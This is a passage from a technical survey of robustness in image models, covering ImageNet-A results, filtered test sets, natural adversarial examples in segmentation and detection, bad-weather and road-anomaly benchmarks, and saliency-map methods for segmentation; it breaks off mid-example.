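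Tang and colleagues removed much of this confusion by training 49 architectures with the same techniques. On ImageNet-A, the transformer Swin-B ranked first, but the convolutional ResNeXt-101 ranked second, ahead of the smaller transformer Swin-S. Across all natural noise, convolutional networks did better than transformers of comparable size. Adversarial training helped transformers against every type of noise tested, which suggests that the fall to 1.68% was partly due to the ResNet-50 architecture. Some lightweight networks gained no robustness from additional data.

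### The scores of 2025 and 2026

The best models now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, still the highest score in the 2026 comparison by Mishra and colleagues. SigLIP 2, a model trained on image-text pairs, reached 90.5%. These scores are zero-shot: the model compares a photograph with written class names and has had no training on labelled ImageNet examples for the task. Both scores are about level with the 90% estimated for people, but that estimate is too rough to show that models do better.

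Mishra and colleagues also list results from linear probes, which leave a trained network unchanged and add one simple layer trained on ImageNet's labels:

| Model | Main training material | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | Images with text | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| X-Ray | Images with text | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1% | 84.6% |
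| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | Images with text | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| AIMv2 | Images with text | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Franca | Unlabelled images | 84.8% | 56.5% |

The ImageNet column covers 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse, while ImageNet-A has 200 chosen to be distinct. Perception Encoder's similar figures on the two therefore do not mean that hard photographs have become as easy for it as ordinary ones.

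A model's ImageNet score is still a poor guide to how it will do on ImageNet-A. EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 score the same on ImageNet but differ by seven points on ImageNet-A. ViT-22B has the highest ImageNet score in the table but ranks fifth on ImageNet-A, although its figures come from a slightly different test procedure. *DINOv3* (2025) likewise finds that on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the best models trained on image-text pairs now outperform the best models trained on labels.

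High scores are also not universal. In another test, Mishra and colleagues compared general-purpose embedding models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. X-Ray scored 68.6% on ImageNet-A, while its competitors scored between 14.9% and 53.1%. X-Ray's score was about 20 points below its linear-probe score, so the method used to get an answer from a model can affect the result almost as much as the choice of model.

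### Data, size and training method

Web-scale data may explain part of the rise, but not all of it. *DINOv2* (2023) compared transformers trained on different collections, again with linear probes. MAE, trained on the standard ImageNet, got 10.2%. iBOT, trained on the larger ImageNet-22K, got 41.5%, and OpenCLIP, trained on two billion images with text from the web, got 63.8%. However, these networks also differed in size and training method. DINO, for example, used the same images as MAE with a smaller network and got 23.9%.

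A network may not need to see the web images itself. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained networks called Proteus to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million standard ImageNet images. The large version got 68.7% on ImageNet-A, against 71.4% for a DINOv2 model of the same size. The paper suggests that lack of training data may explain the remaining gap. Proteus did benefit indirectly from the 142 million images used to train DINOv2. But the results show that a network can improve greatly on hard photographs without more of them in its own training set, if it learns from a better teacher.

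In the same comparison, DINOv2's score on ImageNet-A rose with model size. The small, medium and large versions, all trained on the same collection, scored 34.1%, 55.5% and 71.4%. A standard test can also mislead someone choosing between models. The medium Proteus scored higher than the medium DINOv2 on ordinary ImageNet, 84.9% to 83.4%, but lower on ImageNet-A, 52.4% to 55.5%.

Changing the training method can improve robustness even when the data stay the same. Bolya and colleagues altered their training procedure step by step while keeping the computing budget and a collection of 2.3 billion image-text pairs fixed. Ending training at a higher resolution raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average over six tests, including ImageNet-A, by 1.4. Doubling the number of images the model compared at once, which also doubled the total number processed, added 0.6 and 1.1 points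 respectively. The researchers conclude that ordinary accuracy depends more on data, while robustness can also improve through better training.

The final Perception Encoder combined all of these. Its largest version has 1.9 billion parameters for images, takes pictures 448 pixels wide, and was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised its ImageNet-A score from 91.2% to 92.6%. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters and 224-pixel pictures, scored 62.4%. The larger version's higher resolution may explain part of the difference, because small objects cover more pixels.

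### Whether test photographs leaked into training

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and its makers published the collection. The training data of a model trained on billions of web images may therefore include some of them, perhaps next to text naming the object, in which case a high score would partly reflect memorization.

Leakage is less of a concern for older results. DeiT-base trained only on standard ImageNet, and the filter would have deleted nearly any ImageNet training photograph among the candidates, because a ResNet-50 classifies most of its own training images correctly. The rise from about 2% to 28% is therefore very unlikely to come from leakage, but this reasoning does not apply to the rise from 28% to over 90%.

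Leakage alone is still a poor explanation for that later rise. The three versions of Perception Encoder drew on the same web pairs, yet their scores range from 62.4% to 92.6%. This is not conclusive, because a larger model can memorise more. But scores also rose from 71.9% for the smallest version to 88.2% for the largest on ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken specially for the test.

To settle this, researchers would have to search the training data for copies and near-copies of the 7,500 photographs, then compare accuracy on those with and without a match. Testing the model on new photographs taken after the training data were collected would be better still. Until then, 92.6% is best read as an upper estimate of the model's accuracy on unfamiliar photographs of this kind.

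### Whether a filtered test is fair

The main objection to ImageNet-A is that it includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. That network was therefore guaranteed to score near zero, and its score does not measure its accuracy on difficult photographs in general. Filtering also discards the information needed to estimate how common such photographs are. A model that misclassifies one image in a million would still score zero on a test made only of its errors.

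The errors transfer to other models, which answers the first part of this objection. Nobody used DenseNet-121 or DeiT-base to choose the photographs, so the selection did not fix their accuracies of 2.16% and 28.2% in advance. These results show that the filter found images that were hard for the networks of the time, not just for one network. But transfer doesn't measure how common such images are, since a photograph that every model misclassifies could still be extremely rare.

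The filter may also distort comparisons between models. A network that resembles ResNet-50 is likely to share more of its errors than an equally good network of another kind, and so to score lower. This could explain part of the early lead of transformers. In the matched comparison by Tang and colleagues, ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet-50, ranked first on three other tests of natural noise but second to Swin-B on ImageNet-A. Such a bias would produce this pattern, though Swin-B may simply be better at these photographs. Filtering with several unrelated networks would reduce the bias.

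Progress since 2019 has also weakened the claim that all models share these failures. Perception Encoder misclassifies only about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and some of those errors may come from faulty labels. The dataset is now mainly a collection of photographs that earlier models got wrong. ImageNet-Hard shows that filtering with a stronger model still finds difficult photographs. To learn whether the newest models share their remaining failures, researchers would need to filter photographs with one of them and test the others on the results.

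### Accidents and attackers

How often accidental failures occur depends on the share of hard images. If one photograph in a thousand is hard, a user who submits ten a day will come across one about every three months. An attacker does not have to wait, because they can filter photographs with any freely available network, which is how ImageNet-A was built. Because failures transfer between models, many of the photographs they keep will also cause errors in a model they have never had access to, and none will show signs of tampering.

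Better models make this harder but do not prevent it. The largest Perception Encoder classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so an attacker who picked five at random would have about a 32% chance (1 − 0.926⁵) of getting at least one that it misclassifies. With access to the model, the attacker could try all 7,500 and keep the few hundred that succeed. A developer can use a random sample of everyday images to estimate how often accidental failures will happen, but that estimate does not limit what someone could find by searching. Developers who are worried about attackers therefore have to search for failures as well.

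## What a natural adversarial example would be in segmentation

A classifier fails on a photograph when it predicts the wrong class, but a segmentation model labels every pixel and nearly always gets some wrong. On a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a model that labels 95% of the pixels correctly still gets about 105,000 wrong. A definition of a natural adversarial example that required only one wrong pixel would therefore include almost every photograph, while one that required every pixel to be wrong would include almost none.

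It is easier to decide what counts as an adversarial example in a perturbation attack, because the attacker can choose beforehand which region should change, as in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, and then check whether it did. An unaltered photograph has no such target, so a researcher has to decide which errors are serious enough to count.

### How a mask can be wrong

Every pixel gets some label, so the pixels of a missed object are always assigned to another class. A model that labels a pedestrian's pixels "road" merges the pedestrian with the surroundings, while one that labels them "traffic sign" has found an object but misclassified it, as the models of Achara and colleagues often did. A model can also mark a person where there is only a shadow, or find the right object and draw its edge badly.

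IoU is 0 whether the model misses an object or mislabels it, and an object the model falsely detects has no true mask to compare against. An inaccurate boundary gives a value between 0 and 1 that depends heavily on the object's size. Suppose a mask falls one pixel short on every side of a square object. If the object is 100 pixels wide, IoU is 98²/100², or 0.96. If it is 10 pixels wide, IoU is 8²/10², or 0.64.

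Two careful annotators can easily differ by a pixel at an edge, so an IoU of 0.64 on a tiny object may reflect only ordinary disagreement. Many benchmarks mark doubtful pixels "void" and leave them out of the score. This avoids penalizing a model unfairly, but it doesn't measure how much people agree about an object.

### A working criterion

A usable criterion has to apply to individual objects, because a model can miss one pedestrian and label the rest of the street correctly. An object in an unmodified image could count as adversarial if several annotators independently give it the same class and nearly the same outline, but several models have a low IoU for it. Annotator agreement can also be measured by IoU, averaged over all pairs of the annotators' outlines. Reasonable starting thresholds would be an average of at least 0.8 between annotators and less than 0.2 for each model.

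These thresholds are choices, so a study should report whether different thresholds would change its findings. The predicted and true classes also need to be clearly different. Labelling a van "car" gives an IoU of 0 for the van, but few people would call it a bad mistake.

An image can qualify as a natural adversarial example even if only one named model fails on it. Requiring several models to fail is meant to exclude chance errors from a single training run. Even with that requirement, anyone studying saliency maps on the image has to confirm that the model under study fails on it.

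Measuring IoU for one object takes some care, because a semantic mask does not separate neighbours of the same class. If two sheep stand close together, the model may cover both with one connected patch. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for unexpected objects in road scenes, use an adjusted score that allows for this:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Here k is the set of pixels in the true object, P is the set of pixels in all connected pieces of the predicted mask that touch k, and A is the set of pixels that belong to other true objects. Suppose one sheep covers 2,000 pixels. A predicted patch of 5,000 pixels covers 1,800 of them, along with 2,900 pixels of a second sheep and 300 pixels of grass. Ordinary IoU for the first sheep is 1,800/5,200, or 0.35. Leaving out the second sheep's pixels gives 1,800/2,300, or 0.78, which better reflects how well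 the model found the first sheep.

False objects need a separate rule, since there is no k to start from. Chan and colleagues calculate the share of each predicted piece's pixels that lie on a true object. A piece with a share near zero would be adversarial if annotators agree that nothing of that class is there.

### What an image-wide score hides

Suppose a street photograph shows one pedestrian nearby, covering 60,000 pixels, and another far off, covering 2,000. The model labels the distant pedestrian "road" and gets everything else right. It labels 99.9% of the image's 2,097,152 pixels correctly. IoU for the person class is 60,000/62,000, or 0.97. If the road has 800,000 pixels and the image has ten classes, the mean IoU is 0.997, even though the IoU for the distant pedestrian alone is 0.

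Pooling the pixels of a whole test set, a common way to compute IoU, dilutes the loss further. If people cover 5 million pixels in the set, this pedestrian lowers the person score by 0.04 percentage points. The example is not extreme, since the average obstacle in one of the two image sets of Chan and colleagues covers 0.10% of the picture, or about 2,100 pixels at this resolution.

Their results show the same effect with real models. They tested methods that flag pixels belonging to no familiar class, and scored each method by pixel and by object. The best method on their set of unusual objects had a pixel score of 85.5 out of 100. With an sIoU above 0.5 as the requirement, it found 147 of the 262 objects, missed 115, and marked 421 false ones. The F1 score, which combines these counts, was

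2 × 147 / (2 × 147 + 115 + 421) = 0.35

Large objects dominate the pixel score, so a method can do well on it while losing many small ones.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares image features with written class names to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. It reports a pixel score of 95.1 and an object-level F1 of 48.7 on the same set of unusual objects. He and colleagues had labels for only ten of the photographs, and the benchmark keeps the labels for the other 100 hidden, so the two scores may not come from the same photographs.

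### The search for a filtered segmentation set

Adversarial filtration, the method behind ImageNet-A, would be the obvious way to collect such objects. One arXiv search for a segmentation dataset built this way found only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks and colleagues made for classifiers. That is weak evidence that no such dataset exists. One may describe its images as "hard cases" or "failure cases", or may have been released through a company or a medical journal.

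Annotation time is a likely obstacle. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that annotators needed 3.3 hours per image to outline objects in street photographs taken in bad weather. At that rate, three independent outlines of 1,000 images would take 9,900 hours. It would take less time to have one person outline everything and ask the others only about objects that several models had missed.

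### Natural Adversarial Objects

Researchers have also applied filtration to object detectors, which draw boxes instead of masks. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on the training set of Open Images, a collection of about 1.9 million labelled photographs. The detector was trained to recognise the 80 classes of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

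They kept an image if the detector made a serious error with a confidence above 0.8. An error was serious if the detector drew a box that matched no true box, or matched a true box but named the wrong class. A match means an IoU above 0.5. This left 43,860 images. Five annotators then checked each one and removed, by majority vote, wrong labels, badly fitting boxes, and objects that were blurred, partly hidden or only pictures of the real thing. The final set has 7,934 images, 18.1% of the candidates.

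The researchers scored seven detectors by mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and for being more confident in correct boxes than in false ones. Six of them have scores on the same COCO validation images:

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, ignoring boxes on objects outside the 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 (used as the filter) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
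| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

Detectors that had no part in the filtering also lost much of their score, so the failures transfer. The last column weakens the result somewhat, because Faster R-CNN does slightly better than on COCO once boxes on unfamiliar objects no longer count as errors. The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to filtering, such as the number of labelled objects per image, which is about seven in COCO's validation set and 1.25 in the filtered set.

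Seven of the eight sample failures that Lau and colleagues illustrate involve objects outside the 80 classes, such as a shark detected as an airplane and a coin detected as a clock. Unlike a classifier, a detector can handle the shark correctly by not drawing a box around it. A segmentation model with a "background" class can also handle it correctly by labeling its pixels as background, and would produce a false object if it labeled them "airplane". Many street-scene models have no background class, so any label they give an object outside their classes is wrong.

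To find the cause of the errors, Lau and colleagues also cut out detected objects and placed them on six new backgrounds, including a beach, a forest and a road. Detection confidence changed little. The detectors apparently ignored the fact that an "airplane" was under water, which is the opposite of the background errors in ImageNet-A. But the researchers had excluded missed objects, which they considered common in crowded scenes, so their experiment cannot show whether an unusual setting makes a detector miss an object.

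The images are unmodified, people have checked them, and a model fails on every one. They don't meet the segmentation criterion because they have boxes instead of outlines, three of five annotators were enough to decide a vote, and missed objects were not considered when the images were chosen.

### Unexpected objects on the road

Road-scene benchmarks do have pixel-level labels. Chan and colleagues built two such test sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web with 26 types of unusual object, such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. At least three people reviewed each labelled image, though reviewing an existing outline is a weaker check than drawing a new one.

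These are real images with careful outlines, but the researchers chose objects that fit none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, the street dataset most such models train on. A model limited to those classes has no correct label for a sleigh, so the photographs resemble ImageNet-O more than ImageNet-A. They become relevant if the test covers only the road mask, because "not road" is a correct answer for a sleigh, and labeling it "road" is a dangerous mistake whatever other classes the model has. Neither set was built by selecting images that models get wrong.

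The earlier *Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) mixes real and composite images. One part pastes cats, sofas, boats and other objects into Cityscapes photographs, and another uses objects from the web. Neither part meets the requirement that images be unmodified. A third part has 100 validation and 275 test images, which are real photographs of small hazards on roads and in car parks.

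For that part, Blum and colleagues removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes has classes for both. This made sense for a test of unfamiliar objects, but the removed photographs may be better candidates for natural adversarial examples. A model with a person class can label a child correctly, so missing the child would be a clear failure.

Scores for finding unfamiliar objects now vary widely between methods. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists results on RoadAnomaly, a 60-image forerunner of RoadAnomaly21. The best method had a pixel score of 95.21, and the paper's own method, which needs no extra training, had 50.02. When tuned to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, the best method wrongly flagged 2.11% of the other pixels, and the paper's method wrongly flagged 61.55%. With so few images and no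 object-level scores, the 95.21 is weak evidence of how well the best method finds small objects.

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for their narrow range of scenes and introduces the ComsAmy benchmark, which combines unexpected objects with varied weather. This combination makes failures more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the object or the weather caused them.

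### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

Bad-weather datasets are useful here because they show ordinary cars, people and signs, which the model has classes for. ACDC contains 4,006 real photographs from Switzerland, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues chose stretches of video where the condition was severe and labelled the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

Their annotation procedure comes close to the human half of the criterion. An annotator first labelled only the pixels that were clear from the photograph, then used the surrounding video and a picture of the same place in good weather to fill in the gaps and correct mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the two stages. A person could label an object outside that mask from the photograph alone, although the procedure does not test whether a second person would have drawn the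 same outline.

Models trained only on Cityscapes have improved greatly on ACDC since 2021, when the dataset's authors reported a mean IoU of 38.0 for their baseline. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares methods by condition:

| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
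| FADA (2024) | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 57.4 |
| The 2026 method | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

Night scores have more than doubled, but most of that gain came by 2024, and night remains far behind the other conditions. The drop from ordinary images is still large. In *FRIEREN* (2025), one model's mean IoU fell from 81.86 on Cityscapes to 61.85 on ACDC, and training it on unlabelled ACDC photographs raised it only to 66.08. Labels help more, and *LiDSeg* (2026), a compact model trained on ACDC's labels, reached 75.07, with night again the hardest condition.

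These scores overstate how often models fail where people succeed. ACDC's standard evaluation includes pixels that annotators could label only by using the video or the good-weather picture. A model that mislabels those pixels at night may do no worse than a person who sees only the same photograph. The scores also pool thousands of objects, so a mean IoU of 57.9 could come from many imprecise object boundaries or from a smaller number of pedestrians missed entirely.

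ACDC is nevertheless a good place to start a filtered set. A researcher could run several Cityscapes-trained models on the 2,006 images with public labels, leave out objects that lie mostly in the doubtful mask, and keep the remaining objects whose sIoU is below 0.2 for every model. A few extra annotators could then outline these objects independently. All the resulting examples would show bad weather or darkness, so they would cover only a narrow range of possible failures.

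WildDash, another driving benchmark, is broader. Its images come from many parts of the world and cover a range of expected causes of failure, including images that are not of roads. Sakaridis and colleagues count 226 adverse-condition images in it with reliable pixel labels for the same 19 classes. The images are real, and the models were trained on most of the relevant classes, but a given model may not fail on an image that contains an expected cause of failure.

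### Camouflaged objects

Photographs of camouflaged animals are unaltered and hard to segment, but they are doubtful candidates for natural adversarial examples because camouflage can also deceive people. An annotator who knows there is a moth on the bark may trace it accurately after a minute's search, while someone seeing the picture for the first time may find nothing. Researchers would need to check that people can locate the animal in each photograph without being told where it is.

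Segment Anything, a Meta model, outlines whatever a user points to. The original version returns outlines without class names, so a test of it can find bad edges and incomplete objects but not wrong classes. A click on the moth also gives the model the moth's location, so a failure after the click differs from a failure by a street model that has to find every pedestrian by itself.

### Damage that spreads across the image

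An object can also be lost because of something elsewhere in the picture. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, divided Cityscapes photographs into square patches and added noise, artificial snow or extra brightness to about half of them. They then measured accuracy separately in the damaged and undamaged patches. At the highest severity, four of their models scored as follows:

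| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Noise: damaged patches | Noise: undamaged patches | Snow: damaged patches | Snow: undamaged patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 11.6% | 60.4% |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0% | 12.2% | 52.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |

PIDNet-S lost about 27 percentage points in unaltered areas of the image. SegFormer, a transformer, lost only about three with noise and six with snow. The researchers suggest that transformers can make better use of the intact parts of the image.

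The ranking reversed under computed attacks. A perturbation confined to a 100 by 100 pixel square in the centre cut a transformer's accuracy outside the square from 73% to 25%, while some convolutional networks were much less affected. The 25% is a worst case, because a pixel counts as wrong if any of three separate attacks changed it. Even so, resistance to computed attacks is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will handle other kinds of damage.

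None of these pictures is a natural adversarial example, because the damage was artificial. A low sun or a dirty windscreen can spoil part of a real photograph in a similar way, though the size of the effect may differ. Anyone collecting failures should keep the whole photograph, because a crop around a pedestrian the model missed might cut out the glare that caused the error.

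## How saliency maps are computed for segmentation, and what they explain when the mask is wrong

A saliency map for a segmentation model explains the model's output for a chosen class over a chosen region. When the model segments an object correctly, the predicted and true masks coincide, so the region is easy to choose. On a natural adversarial example the two masks differ, so a map computed over the predicted mask also differs from one computed over the true mask.

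### From one pixel to a region

Gipiškis writes the logit of class c at the output pixel in row i and column j as g_c(x_ij). Its gradient with respect to the image x is a saliency map for that one pixel. To explain a target region A, add up the logits of class c inside it:

g_{c,A}(x) = Σ_{(i,j)∈A} g_c(x_ij)

Then differentiate the total with respect to the image:

G_A(x, c) = ∂g_{c,A}(x)/∂x = Σ_{(i,j)∈A} ∂g_c(x_ij)/∂x

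The last step holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The map for a region is therefore the sum of its single-pixel maps, and one backward pass computes it. Influences can cancel in this sum, so an input pixel that raises one output logit by 2 and lowers another by 2 gets the value 0, as if it had no effect. The calculation treats A as fixed, even when A is a predicted mask that would change with the image.

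The size of the region affects the values too. A sum grows with the number of pixels. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* that averaging gives large lesions systematically lower values than small ones, because distant parts of a large lesion barely affect each other. To make lesions comparable, they kept the strongest gradient from any output voxel in the lesion to each input voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), along with its sign.

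Some researchers, including Sakib and colleagues in their benchmark, measure a region by its average probability instead of its logits. This matters if the map is a gradient. In a two-class model, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. The factor is 0.25 for an undecided pixel and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Pixels that the model confidently misses therefore contribute almost nothing to the map, so logits are safer for studying bad failures.

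### Grad-CAM for a region

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers extended Grad-CAM to segmentation in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020). Their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, replaces the classifier's single logit with the sum over A. Each of the chosen layer's internal maps, or feature maps, F^k then gets a weight, which is the average gradient over its N positions:

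w_k = (1/N) Σ_{u,v} ∂g_{c,A}(x)/∂F^k_uv

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k F^k)

The region A can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) object in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that Seg-Grad-CAM averages the gradients and so discards their location. Suppose a feature map has only two positions, left and right, both with the value 4, and the region's score depends only on the left one, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so Seg-Grad-CAM gives both positions the value 2. If the region is one of two cars, the saliency map can highlight the other car as well.

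Seg-XRes-CAM multiplies each value in the feature map by its own gradient, which gives 4 on the left and 0 on the right. In practice it first pools the gradients over small windows:

L = ReLU(Σ_k Up[Pool(∂g_{c,A}/∂F^k)] ⊙ F^k)

Pool takes the mean or the maximum in each window, Up enlarges the result to the size of the feature map, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. With mean pooling and a window as large as the whole feature map, the method reduces to Seg-Grad-CAM. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) applies the same remedy without the pooling. It cites a classifier for which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart as evidence of a collapsed lung.

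Hasany and colleagues compared the methods by eye on a handful of images. Seg-XRes-CAM's maps stayed closer to the chosen car, bird or organ, and agreed better with RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image. That supports the argument about location, but a map that stays close to the object can still be wrong about what the model used. They also ran the model again on only the highlighted part of a photograph. With mean pooling, the model sometimes lost the object completely because too little of the picture was left. Maximum pooling kept more and gave a higher Dice score. The user also has to choose the layer, which is another reason two studies can get different maps from the same model.

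### Maps made by covering or removing parts

An occlusion map needs no gradients, but it needs a score to compare before and after covering each patch. Gipiškis tried both Dice and the summed logits. In most of his images, covering a small patch changed Dice only in the third decimal place, probably because the network could fill in the gap from its surroundings. He therefore rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This makes the pattern visible but hides how large the changes are, since Dice values between 0.912 and 0.915 get the same colours as values between 0.2 and 0.9. Logits gave more sensitive maps, which makes sense because a logit can fall a long way before any pixel changes class.

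The patch can also cause errors. In Gipiškis's tests, networks sometimes treated a black patch on a light background as an extension of the object, and some large patches made the mask spread into new areas. Blurred patches caused less of this confusion.

Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network instead of parts of the image. Gipiškis's version adds up the class's logits over the pixels that the model assigns to that class, giving a total L_c. It then sets one feature map k to zero, runs the rest of the network, and computes the new total L_c,k. The weight of the feature map is the relative loss:

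w_k = (L_c − L_c,k) / L_c

The saliency map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps. One of his examples is a peach on which the U-Net segmented the cutting line badly. The Ablation-CAM map showed the oval pit but no visible activity along the line, while the gradient map was more scattered than on fruit that the network had segmented well. This example is relevant because the mask was wrong, but it covers only one peach.

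SHAP methods, which are based on game theory, divide the image into units and assign each one the average change in the score when it is added to a combination of the others. The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) applied KernelSHAP to whole-body CT scans, using either whole organs or small blocks as units and removing a unit by giving it the density of air. Blocks often did better on tests of faithfulness, but units that followed the organs were easier to interpret clinically.

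An expert first selects part of the model's mask as the target region. Brioso and colleagues also define a "false positive" score, but it compares the new mask with the model's original mask, not with an annotator's. It measures where removing tissue makes the mask grow, which is different from explaining an object that the model wrongly included in its original mask.

*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) looks for a small part of the image that is enough for the model to reproduce its original mask with a Dice score above 0.9. The search starts from the pixels the model assigned to the class, so it finds what is enough to reproduce that mask, whether or not the mask is correct.

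Sakib and colleagues combine gradients with occlusion in a method called Dual-Evidence Attribution. If A_g is a gradient map and A_r an occlusion map, both scaled from 0 to 1, the combined map is

A_f = 0.65 A_g ⊙ (1 + 0.35 A_r) + 0.35 A_r

A pixel gets 1.23 if it scores 1 in both maps, 0.65 if it scores 1 only in the gradient map, and 0.35 if it scores 1 only in the occlusion map. On the researchers' faithfulness test, the method beat both gradient methods in every run they completed, though not plain occlusion. Its maps change less than occlusion maps do when the image changes slightly.

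### Transformer models

Grad-CAM assumes feature maps laid out like the image, which a convolutional network provides. A vision transformer instead holds a list of tokens, one for each patch of the image, and mixes information between them at every layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in a transformer block from which a user could take the "feature maps", each giving the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Most of the 175 papers it examines, all of which apply Grad-CAM or related methods to transformers, do not fully specify which adaptation they used.

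Arranging the tokens in a grid produces what looks like an ordinary heatmap. With 16 by 16 pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid. But after several rounds of mixing, the token at one position may carry information from anywhere in the image, so a bright cell does not reliably mean that the patch underneath it mattered. Hasany and colleagues included one segmentation model with a transformer encoder and obtained a plausible map for part of a stomach. This shows that the calculation works, but not that the map is right.

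Gradients with respect to the image don't require choosing a layer, and neither does occlusion. *XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) applies occlusion to MedSAM, a transformer that segments medical images. A model trained on images and text picks out the relevant anatomy, and the method covers patches only there, which cut the running time by up to 60%. If something outside that anatomy caused an error in the mask, the method cannot find it because it never covers it.

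One kind of map is also unlikely to look the same across models. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, 2026) estimated the causal effect of input regions on the target area in several foundation models, which are large models trained for many tasks. The models relied on different things, and what a single model relied on could vary from one input to another.

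### What the maps cost

The methods differ in cost by a factor of a thousand or more:

| Method | Passes through the network for one map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies | 50 forward and 50 backward, as used by Gipiškis |
| Ablation-CAM | 256 or 1,024 partial forward passes, one per feature map |
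| Occlusion | 294 forward with patches of 30 by 30 pixels, 2,752 with 10 by 10 |
| RISE | 2,000 forward, as used by Hasany and colleagues |
| KernelSHAP on CT scans | 1,000 or 2,000 combinations, each needing many passes |

KernelSHAP needs a lot of computation for each combination because the model processes a scan in overlapping blocks. Brioso and colleagues stored the results for blocks that a given combination left unchanged, which saved 15% to 30% of the computation. The strongest-gradient method of Spagnolo and colleagues is also computationally demanding because it needs a separate gradient for every output voxel. For a lesion of 93 voxels, about the average size in their data, and 50 noisy copies, it needs 4,650 gradients.

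At 20 milliseconds per pass, occluding 1,000 photographs with the smallest patches would take about 15 hours, which is feasible for a study but too slow for a system in use. Comparing several target regions adds little time. Each pass returns the logits of every class at every pixel, so a researcher who stores them can compute an occlusion map for any region afterwards, whereas a gradient method needs a new backward pass for each region.

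### Predicted mask, true mask or missed area

Published studies choose different target regions, often without discussing the choice. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits over the predicted mask, as Gipiškis does. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* averages the logits over every output pixel. Spagnolo and colleagues criticise that approach because it includes pixels that the model did not assign to the class, and the result does not explain any particular object. Sakib and colleagues use the annotator's mask, partly to avoid an empty target.

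A model with three pixels is enough to show why the choice matters. The image is x = (1, 1, 1), the object covers pixels 1 and 2, and pixel 3 is background. The logits for "object" at the first two pixels are

g(1) = 2x₁ + x₃ = 3

g(2) = x₂ − 3x₃ = −2

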